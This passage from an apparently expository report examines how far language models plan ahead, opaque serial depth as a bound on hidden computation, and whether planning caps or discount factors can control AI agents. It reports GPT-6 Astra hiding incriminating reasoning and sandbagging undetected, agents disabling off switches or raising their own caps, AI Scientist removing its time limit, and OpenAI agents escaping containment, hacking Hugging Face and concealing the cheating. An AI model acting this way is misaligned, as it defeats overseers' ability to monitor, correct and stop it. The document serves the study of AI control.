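This is planning two words ahead. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, because the writer should prepare for the rhyme throughout the second line. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom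 shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

A probe can make a model look more far-sighted than it is. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of open models on couplets. At the line break, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. Replacing the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma-3-27B switch to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept referring back to the word at the end of the first line.

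The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is clear. Ma and Rui also ran their probes on ordinary text, where the probes did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than guessing from how common each word is. Rhyming seems to require preparation that most writing does not.

Other work on open models also finds short horizons. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that signs of planning in a Llama and a Qwen model weakened sharply with distance to the future token but strengthened as the model wrote more. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models that reason in text before they answer. Early in the reasoning, probes found a rough hint of the final answer, but it was less accurate than the answer the same model gave without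 reasoning. The model apparently had no precise plan at the start and worked out the solution as it wrote.

Tests of how many tokens ahead a model plans would also miss foresight it has already learned. A model can write "sell the house" in three tokens because it has learned what usually happens in the years after a sale.

These short horizons also may not hold for the most capable systems. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, planning improved with model size, and Ma and Rui found planning at the line break only in the largest Gemma model. Such experiments require access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders cannot repeat them on a closed model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, and the evidence on it came from its developer, Anthropic.

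## Limits on hidden search set by network architecture

An auditor who cannot find hidden search in a network may still be able to put an upper bound on how much the network could contain. Looking ahead one step at a time requires a sequence of calculations, each depending on the result of the last, and a network has a limited number of calculation stages between input and output. The auditor can count these stages from the network's design, without access to its internal activity or trained weights.

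### Circuit depth

Layer counts are hard to compare because developers divide networks into layers in different ways. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. It breaks a network down into a *circuit* of simple operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The *circuit depth* of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function.

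The circuit must also be reasonably small. Otherwise, a giant table listing the right answer for every input would count as a shallow circuit for almost any problem.

Gates that run in parallel don't add to a circuit's depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two sums, for a depth of 3. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of about log₂ n.

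Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the single input by a weight (depth 1) and removes negative values (1), for a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and removes negative values (1), for a depth of 4.
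3. The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the network would have about a million weights instead of 24, but its depth would rise only to 25. A wider network can evaluate far more possibilities at once, but its chains of reasoning are hardly longer.

### Opaque serial depth

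A language model that reasons in text can carry out a very long chain of calculations, because each token it writes becomes input to its first layer. People can read those tokens. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain that does not pass through anything people can read. For an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, it is the depth of the calculation that produces one token.

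Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated this depth for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. They got 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smaller model's depth and 20 to the larger one's.

These figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is impractical. The bound of 4,490 means that the 1B model cannot do anything between one token and the next that requires a longer chain of gates. The model may not use all this depth, or use any of it to plan. A gate also does not correspond to a step in a plan, since a single layer of this model accounts for about 170 gates.

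The bound also depends on the method. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,954 for the same model. Its method allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software, which finds a bound automatically in a few seconds, gives 5,728. An auditor should compare two models only if the same method produced both figures.

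### How the design changes the bound

In an ordinary transformer, each layer can use hidden activity from earlier tokens, but only from the layers below it. A chain of hidden steps can therefore only move up through the layers, and the model has to write a token to return to the bottom layer. Other designs remove this restriction. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the network and n the number of hidden thoughts in a row.

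| Design | What the model passes on unread | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activity from lower to higher layers | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Reasoning in hidden states | Whole thoughts, from the last layer back to the first | nL(log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored results of earlier runs | No bound |

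The Sokoban network that planned 50 steps ahead is recurrent, so its chain of hidden calculations keeps growing throughout the game. Measuring only the depth of the calculation for a single move would badly understate how much search the network can do.

Reasoning in hidden states has a larger effect. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds a model's final hidden state back into its first layer in place of a written token. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B did this 1,000 times in a row, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A model with persistent memory can read a stored vector, work on it and store the result for next time. Any item in memory may therefore be the product of an unlimited amount of unread computation, much as saved leaf values can carry a capped planner's foresight past its cap.

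Some networks are shallower than they look. Mamba, a recurrent design, passes a hidden state from token to token when it runs, but a shallower circuit can compute the same result in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. Adding useful layers to an ordinary transformer takes further training, but some looped designs allow the number of loops to vary at run time, so an operator might be able to raise that number as easily as a planning cap. An auditor would need to know the highest number of loops the system can use, and recheck it later.

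An auditor can also combine a planning cap, which limits the number of network calls, with architectural depth, which limits the computation within each call. Suppose a planner calls a world model five times in a row, passing hidden states between calls, and then calls an evaluator. If each call has a depth of at most 1,000, the longest chain through the networks has a depth of at most 6,000 per action. This bound holds only if the agent carries nothing unreadable from one action to the next.

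### DiffusionGemma and the question of what is readable

Whether people can read a model's intermediate states can change the depth of its hidden computation more than adding layers does. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together over up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that blends the tokens the model predicts are likely there.

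Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated a depth of 608,016 if people cannot read what passes between rounds. That is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model from which Google adapted it. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is about three times what it would be in normal use.)

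To find out which figure is closer, the researchers removed from each vector all information about tokens with a probability below 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, programming and science. The researchers then examined the tokens that were left in its responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the early rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position. Most of the information passed between rounds seems to consist of readable guesses about the answer, although the tokens that didn't resemble the final text could carry something else.

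Readable intermediate states are of little use unless someone reads them, because the final text can omit information the model used. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". Engels and colleagues also found that monitors could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's responses as from Gemma 4's. However, those responses filled several 256-token blocks, which the model completes one at a time, and its reasoning within a single block may be harder to follow.

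The Gemma 4 figures also cast doubt on an earlier conclusion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. They based this on an example they built, which had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their example had 28 layers to Gemma 3 12B's 48, and they measured it on much shorter texts. For Gemma 4, the same software gave the mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B, a greater depth than the 13,750 it gave the ordinary 31B model.

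### NLS depth

Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at the AI safety group Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule for what counts as readable. They call the resulting measure *NLS depth*, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in a model's computation counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned in its initial training to produce material people can understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
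- It can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training. This excludes hidden vectors and new vocabularies that the model invents for itself.
- The developer has not altered the model to treat the tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own hidden activity.
- Training does not adjust the model by sending error signals back through the tokens, as it does between layers.

The condition about codes rules out a workaround in which a developer trains a model to translate its hidden activity into long passages of text and back again at every step. Everything would then pass through text that might mean nothing to a reader.

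A developer can apply these conditions before training begins, because they concern only the architecture, the training plan and how the model will be run. A direct test of whether people can follow a model's reasoning is possible only after the developer has paid to train it.

Ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning, does not change a model's NLS depth, even if it garbles the written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately because nobody has a clear rule for when reinforcement learning makes text unreadable, and developers could not predict the result. They also worry that requiring legible text would encourage developers to train models to write clean English that does not reflect their actual reasoning. However, a model with a low NLS depth can still write reasoning that nobody can follow or trust, so they recommend direct tests as well.

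For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and texts of S tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and texts of 32,768 tokens, this gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 they calculated in detail. They found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year and take three to four years to double.

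The measure can also raise false alarms. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, 12,200 of the depth comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters and could not plan.

DiffusionGemma has a high NLS depth because its vectors are not tokens, although Engels and colleagues largely managed to translate them. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such translation will keep working as models grow. A regulator would have to choose between a rule that classifies this model as opaque even though its vectors can largely be translated, and a case-by-case judgement that developers could contest.

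### OpenAI's "factor of two"

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, reused some of its layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that safety researchers were alarmed and feared other developers would copy the method and take it further. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka objected that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, but does not by itself suppress written reasoning.

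OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so the comparison is with an unknown figure. The description of Astra's training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives neither a layer count nor a depth.

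Even if accurate, the statement allows for a large change. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would take three to four years. Three calculations of Gemma 3 1B's depth range from 1,954 to 5,728, so using different methods for Astra and GPT-4 could hide a difference larger than a factor of two. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

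An inspector with access to Astra's code could calculate its depth without seeing the weights, but would then have to confirm that OpenAI's servers run the same design with no more loops than declared. Without the code, an outsider could try to infer a limit from how quickly the model produces each token, as an inspector might time an explicit planner. But that time also depends on the hardware and on how many customers share it, which could easily change it by a factor of two, so outsiders currently have to rely on what OpenAI tells them.

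### Long plans in shallow networks

Complexity theory gives some reason to expect shallow networks to be short-sighted. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning when actions have random outcomes is hard to speed up by doing many calculations at once. Under a widely believed conjecture, no circuit of reasonable size can solve all such problems if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much before it writes a token.

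The result describes how depth must grow as problems get larger, and gives no limit for a particular network. For an agent with 1,000 possible states and four actions, a circuit that looks one step further ahead by value iteration multiplies the value of each next state by its probability (depth 1), adds the 1,000 products (10), adds the immediate reward (1) and picks the best of the four actions (2), for a total depth of 14. At γ = 0.9, keeping neglected rewards below 0.1 takes 44 steps and therefore a depth of 616, while at γ = 0.99 it takes 688 steps and a depth of 9,632. Both depths are below the bound for Gemma 3 27B.

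Gemma does not necessarily contain such a planner. Each of its 62 layers can compute only a few weighted sums in a row, so 688 rounds would almost certainly not fit, though 44 might. An auditor who knows how the layers work could therefore set a tighter limit than the depth figure alone, but that limit might still allow dozens of steps.

If the agent can predict exactly where each action leads, a parallel circuit can plan much further ahead. The circuit starts with a table of the best reward for getting from each state to every other in one step. For each pair of states, it joins two one-step routes at every possible midpoint and keeps the best, which gives a table for two steps. Repeating this gives tables for four steps, then eight, and so on. With 1,000 states, each doubling takes a depth of 11, so ten doublings find the best plan of 1,024 steps at a depth of only 110. The circuit needs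 about 20 billion gates, far fewer than the 10²⁶ that Sheffield and colleagues allow. This method fails when actions have random outcomes, because the best action at each midpoint then depends on what has happened so far.

Foresight stored during training needs even less network depth, because an evaluator can return it without searching. A limit on depth therefore restricts only what the network can newly work out. Even then, it restricts the number of calculations the network can do in sequence, which may be much smaller than the number of steps in the plan.

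### What models solve without writing

Tests that forbid written reasoning measure what a model can do with its hidden computation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 sets of tasks, most of which required a single-token answer. Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so on four.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
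| Following chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

In the lookup task, each answer determines where to look next, and Astra made no mistakes even with ten links. The score does not measure how many sequential steps it took. Following the links one at a time takes ten dependent lookups, but a network that doubled the number of links it covered each round would need only four rounds. Similarly, a model may solve a chess puzzle by recognising a pattern or by calculating several moves ahead. But the low scores on sudoku and KenKen suggest that some problems with many interlocking steps remain hard to solve without writing out the steps.

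The researchers also estimated Astra's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human. The existing tasks were too easy to produce a useful estimate, giving 2.5 hours with an enormous margin of error. So the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of two to four hours, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

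Human working time is a poor measure of foresight, since a person may need ten minutes for a long multiplication that involves no planning. But the results show that a model can gain much hidden ability without a matching increase in depth. If Pachocki's statement is correct, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, from 2023. Better training and more stored knowledge probably explain much of the improvement.

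Extra parallel computation helps too. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 points. The numbers contained no reasoning, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. In an ordinary transformer, lengthening the prompt that much adds very little depth.

Hidden ability matters more if a model can also choose what to leave out of its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. A regulator who relied on a depth limit would therefore have to repeat tests like these for every new model, even one with the same depth as its predecessor.

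## Whether limiting capability can replace limiting motivation

An inspector can read a planning cap in a program's code but has to infer how far ahead an agent's goals reach. Regulators would therefore gain a lot if a cap made those goals irrelevant.

Capability control would then replace motivation selection, in the terms of philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control aims to keep an AI from posing a threat whatever its motives, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains.

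A depth cap is an example of what Bostrom calls *stunting*, which limits a system's abilities or information. A low discount factor is closer to *domesticity*, a kind of motivation selection. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes a domestic AI as one whose goals give it reason to interfere with only a limited range of things. A low discount factor restricts that range in time.

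Depth caps and discount factors do not divide cleanly into limits on capability and limits on motivation. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, lists heavily discounted rewards under capability control, as an incentive method that arranges the AI's situation so that cooperating is in its interest. If distant rewards are worth little to the AI, a long-term plot is not worth the immediate risk of detection. Conversely, a depth cap with zero leaf values acts like a limit on goals.

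A planner whose evaluator counts distant rewards would usually get more of what it wants now by searching deeper, so it has a reason to remove a cap on its planning depth. An agent with a low discount factor γ has no such reason to raise γ, because a higher γ would only make it want different things. This difference matters most if the agent can change the limit itself.

### An argument in four premises

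The case for relying on a cap of H steps, whatever the agent's motives, needs four premises:

1. Any plan that could do serious harm requires more than H steps of foresight.
2. The cap bounds the foresight of the whole system.
3. The cap stays in place.
4. The system will not work to lift it.

Even an agent with terrible goals cannot find a dangerous way to pursue them if all four conditions hold, but if any one fails, safety again depends on the agent's goals.

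Premise 2 is true of a simple planner with zero leaf values and an accurate one-step world model, but learned evaluators can account for outcomes beyond the planner's depth limit, and some networks look ahead internally. Premise 3 is most plausible when the developer hosts the model and least plausible when the weights are public, because anyone can then attach a new planner.

### Harm that fits inside the cap

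The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give the best support for premise 1 in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from AI that sets strategy over years, as a chief executive does. People can judge a bridge design on its merits, but they have to see a strategy carried out before they can judge it with confidence. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's usefulness to come from short-term systems. They also argue that the world is too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much with long-range strategy, so people assisted by short-term AI could compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

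Part of their evidence is that chief executives of large Swedish firms scored lower than doctors on army cognitive tests but earned three times as much. This is weak support, because a very capable AI might differ from all of these people far more than they differ from one another.

Osogami's argument for limiting actions supports the same conclusion. Osogami claims that a few actions in combination are not much riskier than single ones, while nobody can be sure that thousands or millions are safe. But neither argument shows how short a dangerous plan can be.

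A cap of H steps stops an agent from choosing a plan only if the plan gives up reward that takes more than H steps to recover. In Saklakov's model of an agent with an off switch, resisting shutdown can quickly gain the agent more reward than it loses. If disabling the switch means giving up one step's reward, the smallest cap at which an agent with no discounting and zero leaf values will disable it depends on the risk of shutdown.

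| Risk of shutdown per step | Smallest cap at which the agent disables the switch |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 |
| 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |

A cap of 5 keeps the switch safe at a 1% risk but not at a 10% risk, so it fails when people are most likely to want the switch. Disabling a real switch would probably take more than one step and might fail, so a real agent might need a higher cap than the table gives.

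Short plans are also harder to catch. The philosopher Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that overseers who can only check a sample of an AI's actions may miss harm that takes only a few actions. If they check a tenth of all actions at random, a three-action plan has a 73% chance of escaping every check, while a 100-action plan has almost no chance.

A series of short plans can also have the effect of a long one. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each company whose computers it is hired to run, and winning a contract takes three steps. Under a cap of five steps, it will keep winning contracts and may end up running the computers of a whole industry. It never planned to become indispensable, but people may find it as hard to switch off as if it had. The cap would only prevent longer plans, such as accepting ten steps of losses to drive out a rival.

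Lowering the cap rules out more of these plans, but it also rules out useful work. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A developer needs a cap high enough for the useful tasks but too low for the dangerous plans. If the most valuable projects take 20 steps and an AI with a cap of 5 already finds it worthwhile to disable the switch, no such cap exists. Bostrom saw the same difficulty with stunting in general.

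People could get around this by doing the long-range planning themselves and giving the AI short pieces of the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar case for more tool-like AI, since inventing cures for diseases takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. This division of labour works only if people can judge each piece and how the pieces fit together. It is also slower, so a competitor that lets its AI plan the whole project may have an advantage.

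### Whether an agent would raise its own cap

Suppose a customer offers a project to any agent able to plan ten steps ahead. An agent that accepts gives up a reward of 1 now for a later payment of 4. The customer pays either in advance, at step 3, or on completion, at step 8. Two agents consider the offer, and both can edit their own settings without losing any reward. One has a planning-depth cap of 5, zero leaf values and no discounting. The other has no cap and a discount factor of 0.7.

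The capped agent has to raise its cap to 10 to qualify for the payment. If the payment comes at step 3, the agent can foresee it and raises the cap, since 4 is more than 1. If the payment comes at step 8, the agent counts it as zero and leaves the cap alone.

The discounting agent values the step-3 payment at 4 × 0.7³, or 1.37, and accepts it. It values the step-8 payment at 4 × 0.7⁸, or 0.23, and declines it. Raising the agent's γ to 0.99 would not change its decision on the step-3 payment, but would make it accept the step-8 payment too.

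| Change | Gain if the payment comes at step 3 | Gain if the payment comes at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Capped agent raises its cap from 5 to 10 | 3 | −1 |
| Discounting agent raises γ from 0.7 to 0.99 | 0 | −0.77 |

Each gain is measured by what the agent values before the change. The cap, unlike the low γ, was keeping its agent from a reward it already wanted.

The capped agent may still raise its cap for the late payment, only later. If the offer is still open at step 3, the payment is five steps away, and the agent raises its cap. The discounting agent values the payment at 0.67 by then and still declines. Once the capped agent has a cap of 10, it can foresee benefits of another increase that are up to ten steps away, so one early reward can lead to a series of increases.

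A learned evaluator can remove the delay. If its leaf values include rewards past the cap, the agent may value the late reward at close to 4 from the start and raise the cap at once.

With zero leaf values, an agent can even have a reason to make its later self more short-sighted. Suppose that at step 5 it will have to choose between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 4 at step 8. At step 0 it can foresee only the 1, but at step 5 it will choose the 4. Judging by the rewards it can foresee at step 0, the agent would gain by permanently fixing the end of its planning at step 5, so that its later self takes the 1. It would then have the kind of fixed lifetime that Lattimore and Hutter showed to be time-consistent.

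To foresee such conflicts, the agent has to predict its own later choices. At step 5 it will choose based on what it can foresee up to step 10, and at step 10 based on what it can foresee up to step 15. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) points out that a planner reasoning this way would extend its horizon into the distant future. A strict cap blocks this calculation, but a world model that had learned how the agent usually behaves could still predict its later choices.

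### When a discount factor is stable

The discounting agent's result is general. Let π_γ be the best policy by the standard of γ, and V_γ the value of a policy by that standard. For any other discount factor γ′,

$$V_{\gamma}(\pi_{\gamma'}) \le V_{\gamma}(\pi_{\gamma})$$

A later self with the same discount factor γ will choose what the agent wants now, so a later self with a different γ can do no better by the agent's current preferences. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function or its discounting.

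This argument depends on γ staying constant. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) shows that an agent whose discount factor changes over time can reverse its earlier preferences. If a developer plans to raise a reliable agent's γ later, the agent has only a weak reason to object. At γ = 0.7, a loss of 0.77 that comes 20 steps from now is equivalent to a loss of about 0.0006 today.

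A patient agent has much more reason to resist being made short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, the late payment is worth 3.69 to it, so it would lose 2.69 by becoming short-sighted and declining the payment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns more generally that an agent may try to reduce its developers' influence to protect its current goals. Training an agent with a low γ from the start is therefore safer than lowering its γ once it can resist.

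An agent with no reason of its own to raise γ can still be bribed to raise it. In the example, anyone could do this by offering the agent an extra reward of 1 now, which more than makes up for the loss of 0.77. A small bribe can be enough even if the change leads to great harm later, because the agent gives that harm little weight.

The guarantee also covers only certain kinds of agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that agents that learn without a world model do not evaluate future scenarios this way, and that Q-learning does not predict how self-modification will affect the agent's later policy.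 A learned reward function might also favour self-modification. Many language-model agents learn by policy-gradient methods that use no world model, so the theorem gives little assurance about them.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically does have a reason to change how it discounts. Suppose it gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t), and at step 3 it will choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 4 at step 8. At step 0, it values the 1 at 0.25 and the 4 at 0.44, so it wants to wait for the 4. At step 3, it will value them at 1 and 0.67 and take the 1. It can therefore gain at step 0 by making its later self more patient. GPT-4o's choices about money fitted a hyperbolic curve much better than an exponential one, so the stability of exponential discounting may not carry over to language models.

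### AI systems that break their own limits

There is some evidence of AI systems removing limits, though not limits on planning depth. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* describes a system that does research and writes papers, and that sometimes modified and launched its own execution script. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* recounts claims that the system had "gone rogue" by removing a time limit it could not meet, but also quotes a more mundane explanation from Jimmy Koppel. The system's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, and removing the time limit is an obvious fix for a timeout.

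Koppel's explanation makes the episode less dramatic but just as relevant to premise 4, because a system that treats its cap as a bug might remove it without any long-term plan or wish for more power.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a more serious case from that year, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Because the agents cheated to finish a task they were already working on, a planning cap long enough for that task might still have let them foresee the benefit of cheating.

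The obvious precaution is to store the cap where the agent cannot write to it. Google DeepMind recommends treating an AI as an untrusted insider and restricting its access. If the cap is protected this way, Premise 4 depends on computer security as well as the agent's incentives. The Hugging Face attack shows that containment can fail.

### Google DeepMind on limited optimisation

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers designs that limit how much, or in what way, an AI optimises when it runs. Such designs could prevent bad behaviour that overseers missed during training. Two examples are the *satisficer*, which takes the first action that scores above a threshold, and the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top few per cent of actions. Both rest on the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than doing the task properly.

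Google DeepMind does not expect the benefits of these designs to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. The same objection applies to a depth cap, which shortens harmless plans as much as harmful ones.

The report is more favourable to myopic training, which need not reduce performance over short horizons. A naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term, so the report recommends adding an overseer's approval, as in MONA. People can often recognise a good plan that they would not have thought of. For instance, a programmer may see that a test covers an important rare case, even if they would not have thought to write it.

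Google DeepMind therefore prefers to change what training rewards, but it doesn't consider this sufficient and accepts that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval. It pairs training with monitoring and access restrictions meant to prevent severe harm even if the AI has the wrong goals. The whole approach assumes gradual progress and covers only the next several increases in scale.

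If people could no longer judge the plans themselves, relying on AI overseers would raise a further problem. In the Center for AI Policy's 2024 podcast *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*, the computer scientist Michael Cohen rejected the idea of controlling reinforcement learners through chains of AI overseers. An agent powerful enough to seize control of the reward system could give every overseer the maximum reward, leaving them no reason to stop it. Training each agent to value only its present reward would weaken the incentive for a takeover only if one could not raise that reward within a single step.

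### Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, are among the co-authors.

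Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent that maximises reward and knows that people might withhold it. Given the opportunity, such an agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to reveal this danger, because giving the agent a real chance to escape would be too dangerous. A fake chance works only if the agent believes it is real, and an agent that recognises the test has good reason to behave well. Cohen warned on the podcast that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests work, and that none would apply to the first agent able to tell it was being tested.

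A depth cap does not fit easily into this proposal. The definition depends on what an algorithm is designed to do, so a planner that can search to any depth may still meet it when its developer ships it with a cap of 5. Banning the planner's development also removes the need to keep a cap in place. A regulator would instead need to detect banned development, which may be easier than checking a setting if that development requires a large data centre.

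Cohen admitted that regulators would have to use crude signs of capability, such as a list of dangerous abilities and the amount of training computation. The ban would cover some harmless systems. However, Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, and would relax the rules once researchers could show that a long-term planner was safe. Osogami agrees that nobody should build such agents but objects to using training computation to identify them.

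*Existential risks from AI?* (2024) also criticizes the proposal, arguing that it misunderstands reinforcement learning. In psychology, reinforcement makes a response more likely, and the learner need not value or seek rewards. A system that did seek them might do its task worse, because other sources of reward could distract it. This is a good reason not to assume that every system trained with rewards seeks them, but it applies less to an explicit planner, which chooses its actions by adding up the rewards it predicts.

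Cohen has also proposed Boxed Myopic AI, an agent outside the scope of the ban. It works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the reward from the present episode. The episode ends when the person presses the button to open the door, before any information can leave. The agent may understand how its actions would affect the world outside, but it has no incentive to influence that world. Cohen acknowledges that the agent is no use for work that requires constant contact with the outside world.

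The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly follows the same approach, since it would prohibit systems able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. But according to Sanders and Casar's summary, a new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. By Cohen and colleagues' reasoning, tests of a sufficiently capable planner might not show whether the removal had worked.

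### Why Carlsmith thinks motivation matters in the end

Carlsmith accepts that limiting capability can help but doubts that it can be enough for the most capable systems. The main problem is that an advanced AI might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise as they unfold. A superintelligent system is, by definition, far better than people at all cognitive tasks, so one that planned worse than people would not be superintelligent. Using superintelligence safely will therefore require what Carlsmith calls a mature science of motivation control.

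This argument does not apply to someone who is content never to build superintelligence. Carlsmith also sees limits on capability as essential for less capable systems, which might do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. A depth cap on these systems could be useful even if it only worked for a few years. *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that a competitor's unrestricted AI would overtake a restricted one, but it also suggests that a restricted system might be almost as useful, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

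Relying on motivation also has a serious weakness, which Carlsmith discusses in an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*. If safety depends on an AI turning down a chance to take control, nobody can safely test it by giving it that chance. Cohen and colleagues start from the same problem and conclude that nobody should build the agent yet. Carlsmith has since argued, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that even limited or temporary success in restraining AI development could make a significant difference. The two positions are now closer in practice, although restraining a whole industry is a much larger task than capping one planner.

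### Using both limits

Bostrom concluded that developers should look for the best set of control methods for their situation, not the single best method. It makes sense to combine a depth cap with a low discount factor because each makes up for a weakness in the other.

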